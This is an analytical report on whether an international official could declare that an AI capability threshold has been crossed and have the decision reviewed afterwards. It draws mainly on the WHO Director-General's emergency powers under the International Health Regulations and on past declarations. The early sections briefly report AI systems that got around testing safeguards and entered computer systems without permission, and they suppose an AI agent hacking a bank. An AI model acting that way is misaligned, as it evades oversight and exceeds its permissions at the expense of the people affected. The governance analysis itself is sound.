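# Emergency declarations that an AI capability threshold has been crossed, with review afterwards

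## Why anyone would declare first and review later

An emergency declaration is a formal finding, by a person or body with the authority to make it, that a dangerous condition exists and that exceptional measures may begin. Most national governments can make one, and so can a few international officials. The best known of these officials is the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for health, who may declare a disease outbreak an emergency of international concern. Experts advise the Director-General beforehand, but the WHO's member states do not vote on the declaration, and any review of whether it was right comes later.

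In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the President of the European Commission asked UN member states to explore creating an institution for artificial intelligence (AI) that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". They made the request in a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Their proposal is loosely comparable to the WHO's power to declare emergencies, which is a natural precedent to study because it has let one official decide quickly on behalf of nearly every state for almost two decades.

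### Capability thresholds and who sets them

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability in an AI system at which agreed precautions should begin. One example might be the ability to give a person with ordinary scientific training substantial help in making a biological weapon, or to break into well-defended computer networks without human direction. Once a system crosses the threshold, its developer is supposed to take extra precautions, such as guarding the system against theft, restricting who may use it or delaying its release. People can disagree about where the threshold should be and about whether a particular system has crossed it.

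At present, the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, write thresholds into their own safety policies, run most of the tests and largely decide what the results mean. A few governments have some say over the companies on their own territory. In *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) quotes Nighat Dad, a former member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, who says the ability to slow AI development lies with "a handful of AI companies and the few governments that host them".

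Those governments belong to developer states, where companies build frontier AI systems, chiefly the United States and China. Every other state is a non-developing state as the term is used here, whatever its income, so Norway and Barbados both count.

States that don't develop AI still bear the consequences, because AI systems and the people who misuse them can reach across borders. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, made this point before an AI safety summit that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown in November 2026. Developers may build models in only a couple of places, he said, but "the risk can travel anywhere". In Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), he also cites a World Bank count of incident response teams, which handle events such as computer break-ins. High-income countries have 500 and low-income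 countries have six.

In an exchange at the summit, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed that a frontier laboratory should have to pay if one of its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) hacked a bank in Barbados. She also agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the laboratory's models in an emergency, as allAfrica (2026) reported. The switch would stop people in Barbados from using a model, but it would not stop somebody in another country from running an agent against the same bank. In that case, Barbados would depend on what a company or a foreign government decides.

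### Asking every state, or trusting one official

Timing matters because AI systems do not improve at a steady, predictable rate. A capability jump is an increase in what they can do that is larger, or comes sooner, than those responsible had planned for. When one happens, precautions that suited last year's system may be inadequate on the day the new one appears. The leaders who signed the September call had in mind recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and entered real-world computer systems without permission.

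Asking every state before anyone acts is very slow, though it would seem to be the fairest course. In January 2022 the United States proposed changes to the WHO's emergency rules, and other states added more than 300 submissions of their own. Member states adopted a much-reduced set in June 2024, which took effect in September 2025, three years and eight months after the first proposal. A vote on a single outbreak would take less time than rewriting the rules, but the World Health Assembly, where member states vote, ordinarily meets once a year, and an outbreak can spread around the world between meetings.

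The UN's work on AI has moved at a similar pace. Secretary-General António Guterres convened an advisory body in 2023, the General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, and the Dialogue first met in July 2026. Tony Oweke, a former Kenyan diplomatic adviser who helped to secure the panel and the Dialogue, told Stokel-Walker that states' next chance to review the two bodies' powers is in 2027 or 2028. A smaller group could act sooner, and the obvious choice is the 15-member UN Security Council. But the United States and China each have a veto there, so either could block a finding about a system built by one of its own companies.

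At the other extreme, states could let one official decide, which takes days or perhaps hours. But the official may be wrong, or may favor the governments that pay the largest share of the budget, and other people suffer the consequences. A needless declaration can reduce a country's trade and visitors, or a company's sales. If the official wrongly stays silent, the harm falls on the people exposed to the danger, who may never learn that anyone considered a declaration.

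Delegated emergency power is a compromise between acting quickly and getting governments to agree first, which is slow. Before any emergency, states agree on a condition, on a person who may declare that it has been met, and on what may follow. That person then acts without asking them again, and somebody reviews the decision afterwards.

Declaring first and reviewing later replaces consent with accountability. Consent before a decision lets a state stop it, or at least keep it from applying at home. Accountability afterwards can't prevent the decision, but it lets the state obtain the reasons, dispute them and attach some consequence to the answer, whether by reversing the decision, narrowing the power or refusing the official another term. A state that delegates a power consents to it in general, including to uses the state will dislike. Most states have neither kind of control over frontier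 AI. The United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights* records Guterres saying that somebody was running an experiment on whole societies "without a plan and without consent".

One serious objection to declaring first and reviewing later is that later accountability cannot undo all the harm from a bad decision, though it can improve future ones. If a mistaken declaration keeps tourists away for a season, a finding a year later will not bring back the hotels' lost business. If an official fails to act and a developer publishes a dangerous system for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies.

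The other objection, a political one, is that states rarely hand over authority before they have been frightened. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global AI governance may become feasible only in a crisis. The WHO's own power fits that view, since governments created it in 2005, after the 2003 outbreak of the respiratory disease SARS. If states wait for a crisis before granting a similar power over AI, it will come too late for that crisis and be available only for later ones.

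### The World Health Organization and its regulations

The WHO dates from 1948. The Assembly of its member states appoints the Director-General, who runs the organisation. The WHO's overview, *International Health Regulations*, gives the number of members as 194, while KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* gives 193, because the United States has left. Yet in 2026 the Assembly agreed to suspend American voting rights from May 2027 if about $280 million in dues stays unpaid, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA's Voting Rights, Retains Iran's*. That decision makes sense only if the Assembly still regards the country as a member.

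The Director-General's emergency power comes from the International Health Regulations (IHR), the WHO's binding rules on the international spread of disease. Member states adopted the IHR in 2005 and amended them in 2024. The rules require states to watch for dangerous outbreaks, report any that might become international emergencies, and maintain the capacity to respond. Palestine became the 197th party in December 2025, so the rules apply almost everywhere.

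How states become bound also matters for any scheme modelled on the WHO's. WHO regulations take effect for every member state that does not reject them by a deadline. This method covers many states quickly, but eleven, including the United States, Germany and Brazil, rejected the 2024 amendments. Most said they needed parliamentary approval first, while the American objection appears to be about sovereignty.

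### Finding, recommending, enforcing and reviewing

"Declaring an emergency" involves four powers, though people often speak of it as one act. An official can hold one of these powers without the others.

The declaration itself is a determination, a formal finding by an authorised person or body that a defined condition exists. Under Article 12 of the IHR, the condition is a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), and the Director-General decides whether one exists. An Emergency Committee of experts chosen by the Director-General advises on that question and on what to recommend. The state where the event is occurring can also give its view. Since the 2024 amendments, the Director-General can also declare a pandemic emergency, a higher level of alert within the PHEIC, but neither declaration itself closes airports.

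Next, the Director-General issues temporary recommendations, which advise states on measures to take during a PHEIC, such as screening travellers. They are not binding, and they lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends them.

A WHO declaration is a finding, and the WHO has no power to make states comply with it. Each government decides what to do within its own borders. Only national governments can order lockdowns, though the WHO's critics sometimes describe a declaration as though it imposed them.

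After-the-fact review examines a determination once it has taken effect. Some reviewers can only draw lessons for next time, while others have authority to confirm, change or reverse the decision. Under the International Health Regulations (IHR), a Review Committee, separate from the Emergency Committee, advises on how the Regulations function, including after a crisis. Its members can criticise a determination but cannot overturn it. Anyone who promises "review" in a proposal for AI should have to say which kind they mean.

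Separating the declaration from enforcement also makes the argument over AI easier to follow. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the Security Council for safeguards. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, replied that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). His objection applies mainly to enforcement, since an official who could only declare that a system had crossed a threshold would not directly constrain anyone.

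The objection still has some force, because others can attach duties to a finding. States drafted the Pandemic Agreement of 2025, a separate treaty, so that the Director-General's determination has legal effects under it too. National legislatures, insurers and buyers of AI services could likewise attach duties to a declaration about an AI system. A developer state that agreed to a body with no enforcement powers would therefore still have reason to care about the body's findings.

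### No such power exists for AI

As of December 2026, no international body has the authority to declare that an AI system has crossed a capability threshold. The UN's scientific panel assesses evidence and the Global Dialogue gives governments a place to talk, but neither can issue a determination with formal effect.

The most ambitious proposal under discussion is still only a request. At the close of the Bridgetown summit, Guterres urged member states to develop within a year a multilateral framework, with independent oversight, for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Gill had already told reporters that the proposed framework was neither a treaty nor regulation, and that countries could use it to build up their national arrangements. By then, 32 states and the European Commission had signed the September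 call, Global Issues reported.

Even if states created everything in that call, someone would still have to determine that a system had crossed a threshold. The new institution would convene governments "when" that happens, but the signatories do not say who makes the determination. If it is the company that built the system or the developer state, that company or government controls whether the meeting happens. The case for delegating the power to make determinations starts from this problem.

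### Three tests for such a power

Three questions apply equally to the WHO's power, to its relatives in other fields and to any version for AI.

The first question is whether the decision is quick enough. The time available runs from the first credible sign of danger to the point at which precautions stop being useful, so a delay that is tolerable for one threat may be too long for another. Delays in reporting the evidence also use up this time. An official who declares within a day of receiving the evidence has still failed the exposed countries if it sat in a laboratory for three months.

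An official can err by declaring an emergency when there is none or by failing to declare one when there is, and a cautious official who avoids the first error will make the second more often. It is hard to judge in hindsight how often officials decide correctly. A declaration may have been sensible on the evidence available at the time even if the danger later faded, and the danger may have faded because of the declaration.

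The last question is whether the people affected can hold the decision-maker accountable. According to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026), Guterres said in Bridgetown that countries exposed to AI should have a voice in decisions about it. A voice can mean very little, such as a seat in a large hall. A harder standard is whether Barbados could obtain the test results behind a declaration, or behind a refusal to make one, and whether anything would happen if the results did not support the decision.

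## How the WHO Director-General declares an emergency, step by step

On paper, a declaration begins with a report from the state where an outbreak or other health event is occurring. WHO staff check the report, and the Director-General then consults that state's government and the Emergency Committee. The World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024) contains the amended Regulations, which set the rules for each step. The eleven states that rejected the amendments remain under the earlier wording, but the core of the procedure dates from 2005 and applies to them too.

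### The first report

Under Article 6, each state must assess health events in its territory. Within 24 hours of an assessment, it must notify WHO of any event that may constitute a PHEIC. It sends the notification through its National IHR Focal Point, an office that WHO can reach at any time. Annex 1, which lists the capacities every state should have, gives national authorities up to 48 hours to assess an urgent report. A government can therefore notify WHO three days after national authorities receive a report and still be on time, and a local clinic may have taken weeks before that to notice anything unusual.

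Officials decide whether to notify by using a flow chart in Annex 2, which the Regulations call the decision instrument. They must always report smallpox, polio, SARS and any new subtype of human influenza. For other events they ask four questions:

- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

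If the answer to any two questions is yes, the state must notify WHO. This is a low bar because, under the annex's guidance, a request for information from foreign officials or the international press is enough for a yes to the last question. An unusual illness that has made the news abroad would qualify even if very few people had it.

*The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)* (Phelan and Gostin, 2025) recounts that earlier versions of the rules worked from a list of diseases. By the 1980s the list had shrunk to plague, cholera and yellow fever, and it did not include SARS. Open questions can catch a disease that nobody has named yet, but the government answering them is also the one with the most to lose from a report. In 2024 states told officials to apply the four questions to clusters of severe respiratory disease of unknown cause. Phelan and Gostin think this adds emphasis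 but no new duty, since officials would probably have applied the questions to such clusters anyway.

Article 8 covers events that get fewer than two yeses but still look worrying. Several states wanted to require governments to consult WHO about these events within 72 hours. WHO's *Technical recommendations of the Review Committee regarding Amendments to the IHR* (2023) advised against this. The committee knew of governments that had counted one yes and three noes but still considered telling WHO informally. It feared that governments might mention fewer such cases if consultation became a legal duty. States agreed that a government "should" consult WHO "in a timely manner", which is firmer than the earlier "may" but sets no deadline.

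### When a government does not cooperate

Article 9 allows WHO to use reports from sources other than governments, such as scientists, health workers and journalists. Before acting on such a report, WHO staff must put it to the government concerned and try to verify it. Other states that find imported or exported cases pointing to a danger abroad must also tell WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable, so an outbreak is harder to hide once it has crossed a border.

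Once WHO asks for verification, Article 10 gives the government 24 hours to reply, or at least acknowledge the request, and to provide any available public health information. WHO also offers to help assess the danger. If the government does not accept the offer and the risk is large enough, WHO "should" tell other states what it knows, taking the government's views into account. The marked-up text in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) shows that the verb was "may" before 2024.

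Several states had proposed a much tougher rule, under which 48 hours without an acceptance would count as a refusal and WHO would then have to share its information immediately. The outbreak in Wuhan supported their case, because WHO first heard of it from unofficial sources and not from the Chinese government, as Phelan and Gostin note. WHO's Review Committee replied that a government may need approval from several ministries and levels of administration before it can answer. It also thought that "take it or leave it" terms would make the article punitive and discourage cooperation.

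WHO has no right to enter a country, so its experts can visit an outbreak only with the government's consent, which they may need for months. A government can therefore decline help, and the only penalty it risks is that its neighbours will hear about the outbreak from someone else.

Article 11 also protects governments that do report. WHO staff can use a notification to verify and assess the event, but without the government's agreement they may not make it generally available to other states until one of several conditions is met. These include confirmed international spread and evidence that the affected state lacks the capacity to contain the disease. The Director-General's determination of a PHEIC is another, so declaring an emergency also allows WHO to share the information.

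Confidentiality gives a nervous government a reason to report early, but it also means that officials in exposed countries may know little when preparation would help them most. States did not adopt a proposal that would have made sharing the normal practice and required WHO only to inform the country where the event is happening, instead of consulting it first.

### Two tiers of alert

Article 1 of the International Health Regulations defines a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) as an extraordinary event that poses a public health risk to other states through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. The definition has no minimum number of cases, deaths or countries. It can apply before anyone falls ill, because an "event" includes an occurrence that only creates a potential for disease. The cause can be natural, accidental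 or deliberate.

The Regulations define a PHEIC as an event "which is determined", under the procedure they set out, to have these features. An equally dangerous outbreak is therefore not a PHEIC in law, and has no special status, unless the Director-General declares it one, which nobody else can do.

A pandemic emergency is a PHEIC that also meets all of the following conditions. It must be caused by a communicable disease that has spread widely to and within several states, is exceeding the capacity of their health systems, and is causing substantial social or economic disruption. For each of these three effects, a high risk is enough. The situation must also require rapid and equitable international action involving the whole of government and society. After determining that a PHEIC exists, the Director-General must also decide whether it is a pandemic emergency.

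Phelan and Gostin point out that the higher tier brings no separate powers under the Regulations. States created it because of events in 2020. The Director-General declared COVID-19 a PHEIC on 30 January, and many governments did little. On 11 March he called it a pandemic, and news organisations reported this as a formal declaration, although the Regulations then gave him no power to make one. The amendments define the higher tier and set out a procedure for declaring it. The risk is that governments will wait for that declaration and treat an ordinary PHEIC as a reason to delay.

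States also considered adding a tier below the PHEIC but decided against it. Proposals included an intermediate alert and regional emergencies that WHO's regional directors could declare. An intermediate alert would help a Director-General who is worried but not convinced, because the only choice now is whether to declare a PHEIC. WHO's Review Committee accepted that such an alert might be useful, but found only limited or mixed evidence that graded alerts improve the response. The committee also expected the extra level to confuse the public, and noted that WHO already posts warnings for governments on a secure website.

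### What the Director-General must weigh

Article 12(4) lists what the Director-General must consider before determining that a PHEIC or a pandemic emergency exists: information from the state where the event is occurring, the Annex 2 decision instrument, the Emergency Committee's advice, and scientific principles and evidence along with other relevant information. The Director-General must also assess the risks to human health, of international spread, and of interference with international traffic. The list has no ranking or scoring system, so two reasonable people could apply it to the same outbreak and disagree.

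Some states wanted agreed criteria for assessing risk. WHO's Review Committee warned that criteria written into the International Health Regulations could be inflexible and unsuited to particular circumstances. It was also cautious about a proposal to add precaution to the Regulations' principles. It reasoned that health measures under the Regulations are supposed to rest on evidence, yet an outbreak may force officials to act before they have enough, and that "precaution" has no commonly accepted meaning outside environmental law.

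The Assembly put neither idea into the binding text. In the accompanying resolution, it asked the Director-General to develop an approach to risk assessment and to review it regularly in consultation with member states. Leaving the ideas out of the binding text keeps the power usable for a danger that nobody foresaw, but it also makes the decision hard to fault afterwards. A reviewer could show that a Director-General ignored something on the list, but would struggle to show that he gave it too little weight.

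### With the event state's agreement, or without it

If the Director-General thinks that a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) is occurring, he must consult the country where the event is occurring about this preliminary determination, under Article 12(2). The rest of the procedure depends on that government's answer.

If the government agrees, the Director-General must seek the Emergency Committee's views on "appropriate temporary recommendations". The paragraph does not require him to ask the committee whether the emergency exists, or to wait for it to meet before he declares one. He can therefore declare the emergency at once and convene the committee afterwards. This first happened in May 2026, over an outbreak of Ebola, according to WHO (2026).

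A lawyer could object that Article 12(4) lists the committee's advice among the matters the Director-General "shall consider", with no exception for cases in which the government agrees, and that he cannot consider advice the committee has not yet given. This objection is probably too weak to defeat the faster reading. Under Article 48 the committee gives its views when the Director-General asks for them, and if he had to ask whether an emergency exists before every declaration, the government's agreement would make hardly any difference to the procedure.

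If the Director-General and the event state do not reach a consensus within 48 hours, Article 12(3) requires the decision to follow the procedure in Article 49. The Director-General convenes the committee, the event state may argue its case, and the committee gives its views to the Director-General, who makes the final decision. A government that objects can obtain a hearing and some delay, but neither it nor the committee has a veto.

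The 48-hour limit covers only the discussion with the government, so the length of the delay is uncertain. Article 49 sets no deadline for convening the committee or for deciding once it has met. The process can be quick, because members may confer by video or electronic message. But every limit counted in hours between Article 6 and Article 12 applies either to states or to a disagreement with one. None requires the Director-General to open the consultation, so a hesitant Director-General can let weeks pass without missing a deadline.

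The procedure is less clear when an outbreak spans two countries. The amended text refers to event states in the plural, which suggests that all of them must agree before the Director-General can skip the committee's view on whether an emergency exists. It does not specify what happens if one government agrees and the other objects.

States kept this division, although one set of proposals would have removed it. The proposals would have required the Director-General only to "seek to consult" the event state, and would have deleted the 48-hour paragraph. WHO's Review Committee thought this would probably be faster, since an unresponsive government could no longer delay the process. But it saw a sovereignty problem if WHO could label a country's outbreak an international emergency without hearing from its government. It also worried that the Emergency Committee might lose its say on whether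 an emergency exists.

As a result, only a dispute by the event state guarantees that the experts will examine whether there is an emergency before the Director-General declares one. This protects a government against a false alarm. Neighbouring countries have no equivalent protection against a missed emergency, because they cannot call the committee if they think the Director-General and the event state have been too relaxed.

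### The Emergency Committee

For each event, the Director-General chooses most of the committee's members from a roster of experts. He also appoints the experts on the roster, but must add one person at the request of each state. He has to choose committee members with the right expertise, "with due regard to" equitable geographical representation. There are no regional quotas, and Article 48 does not mention gender balance, a balance between developed and developing countries, or diversity of scientific opinion, all of which Article 50 requires for a Review Committee.

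At least one committee member should be an expert nominated by a state where the event "is occurring". Until 2024 the wording was "arises", under which only the place of origin clearly had the right to nominate. A country that an outbreak reaches later can now nominate someone too.

The Director-General also supplies the agenda, the information and a draft of any recommendations. The members elect their own chair and write a brief summary report after each meeting. This arrangement is fast because the Director-General can gather influenza specialists one year and toxicologists the next without asking states to negotiate over seats. But the same person selects the advisers, asks them the question and decides what to do with the answer. A Director-General who wanted to avoid disagreement could leave out the experts most likely to object.

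Publicity is the main safeguard. The Director-General must now send all states the committee's membership and views, and the evidence behind any temporary recommendations. Phelan and Gostin write that WHO had already been naming the members since the criticism that followed the 2009 influenza pandemic, so the amendment made that practice mandatory.

The duty to share evidence applies to the recommendations but does not clearly extend to the determination itself. Article 49 also covers declaring and ending an emergency but does not plainly cover a decision not to declare one, so a state has no definite right under that article to an explanation of why the Director-General held back.

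### Rights that belong only to event states

The state where the event is occurring may present its views to the committee, and the Director-General must give it as much notice of the meeting as necessary. The state may not ask for the meeting to be postponed for this purpose. This rule stops a government that objects to a declaration from delaying it by asking for more time to prepare, but it also means that a small health ministry in the middle of an outbreak may have to defend its position to international experts at very short notice.

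Only states where the event has occurred may formally propose ending the emergency, and they may make their case to the committee. They have the strongest motive because most of the lost trade and travel is theirs. A country with no cases may also suffer, for instance if its airline depends on the affected routes, but it has no such right.

Ending an emergency can take more procedure than starting one. Even if everyone agrees, the Director-General must consult the event states, consider the committee's advice and follow Article 49. The test, which states added in 2024, is whether the event still meets the definition. This procedure favours caution, since the Director-General can declare an emergency quickly but can end it only after experts have reviewed it. It can also prolong the damage to a country whose outbreak is over.

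The practical case for giving event states so many privileges is that they hold most of the evidence and are harmed by a mistaken declaration. But neighbouring countries may be harmed if a needed declaration isn't made. Some states proposed requiring the Director-General to consider information from other states and public sources as well. WHO's Review Committee asked which states would count as "other" when several were already exposed, and warned that consulting them all would take time. The proposal failed, but Article 12(4) refers to "other relevant information", so the Director-General can still use anything a neighbour sends him.

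### Recommendations that expire

After determining that a PHEIC exists, the Director-General must issue temporary recommendations. He can address them to affected countries, other countries or both, and they can cover travellers, baggage, cargo, vehicles, goods and post. The options in Article 18 range from no special measures to medical examinations, quarantine and refusal of entry. For the 2026 Ebola outbreak, WHO asked affected countries to screen departing travellers but did not recommend that others suspend flights (*First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026). When drafting recommendations, the Director-General must consider whether a less restrictive or intrusive measure would protect health equally well.

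So many states could accept an official who acts without their vote in large part because his recommendations are not binding. This also means that governments don't have to follow them even when he is right.

The advice can still carry legal weight within countries. *A Lesson Not Learned* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) cites research on COVID-19 showing that governments routinely invoked PHEIC declarations in executive decrees, and that domestic courts considered those declarations when judging whether restrictions were lawful.

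Temporary recommendations expire after three months, but Article 15 lets the Director-General extend them for up to three months at a time. The Ebola committee accordingly met again on 18 August 2026, a day short of three months after its first meeting, as WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) records. No temporary recommendation may continue beyond the second World Health Assembly after the determination. The Assembly usually meets in May, so temporary recommendations can last almost two years after a June determination but only about thirteen months after one in April. For a danger that lasts longer, WHO can issue standing recommendations, which are also non-binding, after taking a Review Committee's advice.

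Automatic expiry forces the Director-General to review the recommendations even if no one challenges them. The PHEIC itself, however, has no expiry date and continues until the Director-General ends it.

### States that go further

Governments often want stricter measures than WHO recommends, and Article 43 permits them within limits. The measures must protect health at least as well as WHO's advice would, and must not restrict traffic or intrude on people more than reasonably available alternatives would. Governments must base them on scientific principles and on available evidence or, if that evidence is insufficient, on available information, including WHO's.

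Governments have extra duties when their measures significantly interfere with international traffic, which generally means refusing people or goods entry or departure, or delaying them for more than 24 hours. A government must explain the health reasons to WHO and, unless a recommendation already covers the measure, must do so within 48 hours of introducing it. Governments can therefore act first and justify the measure afterwards. WHO passes the explanation to other states and may ask the government to reconsider. The government must also review the measure within three months.

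WHO can only ask a government to reconsider a measure that WHO finds unjustified, and the government may keep the measure after reconsidering. Völkerrechtsblog describes governments as having to revise or remove such measures, which is more than the legal text requires. A state harmed by the measure can ask for consultations, and since 2024 the Director-General may help to arrange them. The two sides must keep what they share confidential unless they agree otherwise.

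This weakness affects the first step of the procedure as well as the last. In November 2021 South Africa quickly identified and reported the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus, and other countries responded with widespread travel restrictions. Phelan and Gostin argue that such restrictions encourage governments to delay reporting new outbreaks. A health ministry deciding whether to notify WHO within 24 hours knows that WHO can advise other countries to keep their borders open but cannot make them do so.

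## How fast and how reliably the WHO power has been used

WHO Directors-General have declared nine public health emergencies of international concern (PHEICs) since the current rules took effect in 2007. The fastest came a week after the first formal report of the outbreak, and the slowest almost a year after. In several other serious outbreaks, the Emergency Committee advised against a declaration and the Director-General did not make one.

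### Nine declarations

The table measures time from the day a government notified WHO or, where no single notification stands out, from the first official alert. Polio and the 2024 wave of mpox have no useful starting date, because governments had been reporting both diseases for years. Many of the details up to 2020 come from *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees* (Mullen, Potter and colleagues, 2020).

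| Emergency | First notification or alert | Declared | Days between | Committee's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 18 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 7 | In favour, at its first meeting |
| Polio | None usable | 5 May 2014 | – | In favour, at its first meeting |
| Ebola in West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 | In favour, at its first meeting |
| Zika and related disorders | 1 December 2015 | 1 February 2016 | 62 | In favour, at its first meeting |
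| Ebola in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) | 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 350 | Against at three meetings, in favour at the fourth |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 | Divided on 23 January, in favour on 30 January |
| Mpox | 13 May 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 71 | Against at the first meeting; most members still against at the second |
| Mpox, new wave | None usable | 14 August 2024 | – | In favour, at its first meeting |
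| Bundibugyo Ebola in the DRC and Uganda | 5 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 12 | Not asked beforehand; agreed on 19 May |

For the seven emergencies with a starting date, the median wait before a declaration was 62 days. The waits are only roughly comparable, because some outbreaks looked alarming from the first report and others did not. In May 2022 there were only a handful of mpox cases in Europe, and an immediate declaration would have been hard to defend. The Zika count starts from an alert about neurological disorders, although Brazil had found the virus months earlier.

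No Director-General has refused to declare an emergency that the committee wanted. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, who has held the post since 2017, has twice declared one without the committee's prior support, in 2022 and 2026.

### Waiting for someone to call the committee

A declaration can be late because the Director-General is slow to consult the experts, or because the experts advise waiting. The West African Ebola epidemic is the clearest example of slow consultation.

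WHO published its notice of the Ebola outbreak on 23 March 2014. Margaret Chan, then Director-General, did not convene the emergency committee until 6 August, by which time Guinea, Liberia, Nigeria and Sierra Leone had all reported cases. The committee took two days to agree that the epidemic met every part of the definition of a public health emergency of international concern, and Chan declared one the next day. The declaration came 138 days after the notice, and 136 of those days passed before the committee met.

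While the epidemic was still growing, Gostin and Friedman (2014), in *Ebola: A Crisis in Global Health Leadership*, blamed a shortage of money that left WHO unable to respond quickly, and governments that had not built the health capacities the Regulations require and had faced no penalty for it. These are good explanations for the weak response on the ground, but they explain the late declaration less well, since a declaration costs very little. WHO more likely hesitated to declare because it feared how other countries would react. Mullen and colleagues note that WHO's leaders have worried openly about declarations setting off travel and trade restrictions.

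WHO can convene experts much faster than it did in 2014. The first Emergency Committee, in 2009, met by teleconference within 48 hours of the decision to call it, according to *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*. Director-General Margaret Chan declared the H1N1 emergency on the day of that meeting, even though the experts said they needed more information about the virus.

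### When the committee advised waiting

In the Ebola outbreak that began in the eastern DRC in August 2018, the committee was the main source of delay. It met in October 2018, April 2019 and June 2019, and advised against a declaration each time. In one statement, its members called the outbreak extraordinary and accepted that it might spread abroad, but thought formal recommendations would not improve the response. By the June meeting, people had fallen ill in neighbouring Uganda, which the committee acknowledged was international spread. After a long debate about the unintended consequences of declaring an emergency, it still found that the outbreak did not meet all the criteria.

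A month later the committee changed its advice, mainly because of a case in Goma, a city of about two million people and a transport hub. Goma is in the DRC, so the Ugandan cases in June were stronger evidence of international spread. The members also thought the world was paying too little attention, which is not part of the definition.

The committee may still have been right to worry that a declaration would lead neighbours to close their borders and make it harder to move staff and supplies. Mullen and colleagues argue that the Regulations give the experts no authority to weigh political and social effects, and that WHO should deal with unjustified travel restrictions separately. That is probably too strict, since the Director-General must assess the risk of interference with international traffic and may want advice on it. But if the experts think an emergency exists and that declaring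 it would do harm, they should say both, because advising that the definition isn't met would hide the real disagreement.

Jee (2020), one of the COVID-19 committee's 15 members, describes its meetings in *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak*. On 22 January 2020, the committee had too little information from China to reach a view. The next day the members split almost evenly, and the committee concluded that it was too early to declare an emergency. They met again on 30 January, when more countries had reported cases, and supported a declaration. Some members had disliked having to choose between a full emergency and nothing, and Tedros later called for an intermediate level.

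WHO's well-known one-week delay in declaring COVID-19 an emergency, from 23 to 30 January 2020, may not have mattered much, because many governments did little even after the declaration. An earlier declaration would have reached the same governments with weaker evidence behind it, though it could have helped the few that were ready to act on a warning.

At the first meeting on mpox, in June 2022, committee members noted that there were few severe cases but that the disease was spreading in countries with no history of outbreaks. They advised against declaring an emergency. Most still opposed a declaration at the second meeting in July, but Director-General Tedros made one anyway. *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2025) records this as the first time a Director-General had overruled the committee on whether to declare an emergency. The Regulations had always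 allowed it, but until then it was unclear whether any Director-General would be willing to use that power.

### Outbreaks that never became emergencies

The most prominent refusal to declare an emergency concerned Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), which is caused by a coronavirus first identified in 2012. WHO received the first notification on 22 September 2012, but the committee did not meet until 9 July 2013, more than nine months later. It met ten times, the last in September 2015, and never recommended a declaration.

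The experts advised that MERS was not an emergency mainly because it did not spread steadily from person to person and most outbreaks stayed within hospitals. In 2015, however, South Korea, far from the Middle East, had 186 confirmed cases and 38 deaths. At the last meeting the committee warned that the world remained at significant risk of further outbreaks, which is hard to reconcile with its advice that there was no emergency.

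MERS has not caused a pandemic, so the refusal looks sound in hindsight. But the members could not have known in 2013 that it wouldn't, and the outcome may have been partly luck.

Committees also advised against declaring an emergency for yellow fever in Angola and the DRC in 2016, after two meetings, and for a separate Ebola outbreak in the DRC in May 2018, after one. In the Ebola case, the experts thought the response was already fast and thorough. They reasoned that a well-managed outbreak is not an emergency, but the definition concerns the danger and the possible need for international coordination.

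### Whether committees apply the criteria consistently

Mullen and colleagues tested this by reading all 66 statements that WHO published after committee meetings between 2009 and early 2020. The statements covered nine outbreaks, six of which WHO declared emergencies. The researchers recorded whether the experts had addressed the three parts of the definition (an extraordinary event, international spread and a possible need for coordination). They also noted other reasons the experts gave, such as gaps in knowledge or an approaching mass gathering.

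Researchers found that WHO's expert committees were considerably inconsistent in applying the three parts of the definition of an emergency. The statement from the first Zika meeting, which led to a declaration, did not explicitly address any of them. For yellow fever, the experts accepted that the disease could spread internationally and that more international support was needed, yet advised against declaring an emergency. Committees cited how little was known about the virus as a reason to call H1N1 and Zika extraordinary, but never applied that label to MERS or, in the early meetings, to COVID-19. They counted the Hajj, the annual pilgrimage to Mecca, as a risk of international spread for polio but not for MERS, although MERS was centred on Saudi Arabia.

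Mullen and colleagues left out press conferences, where the committee's chair often explains more, so the members may have reasoned better than their statements suggest. Poor explanations also don't prove that the decisions were wrong. But other governments mostly have only the statements to go on, and they cannot tell a sound decision from a political one if the stated reasons change from one outbreak to the next.

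*How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?* extends the analysis to 101 statements from April 2009 to November 2023. It confirms the inconsistency but also finds improvement. Statements averaged 1,020 words before COVID-19 and 2,992 afterwards, and the mpox committee was the first to discuss all three parts of the definition clearly. However, the same committee's 2023 statement advising an end to the emergency lacked a similar discussion.

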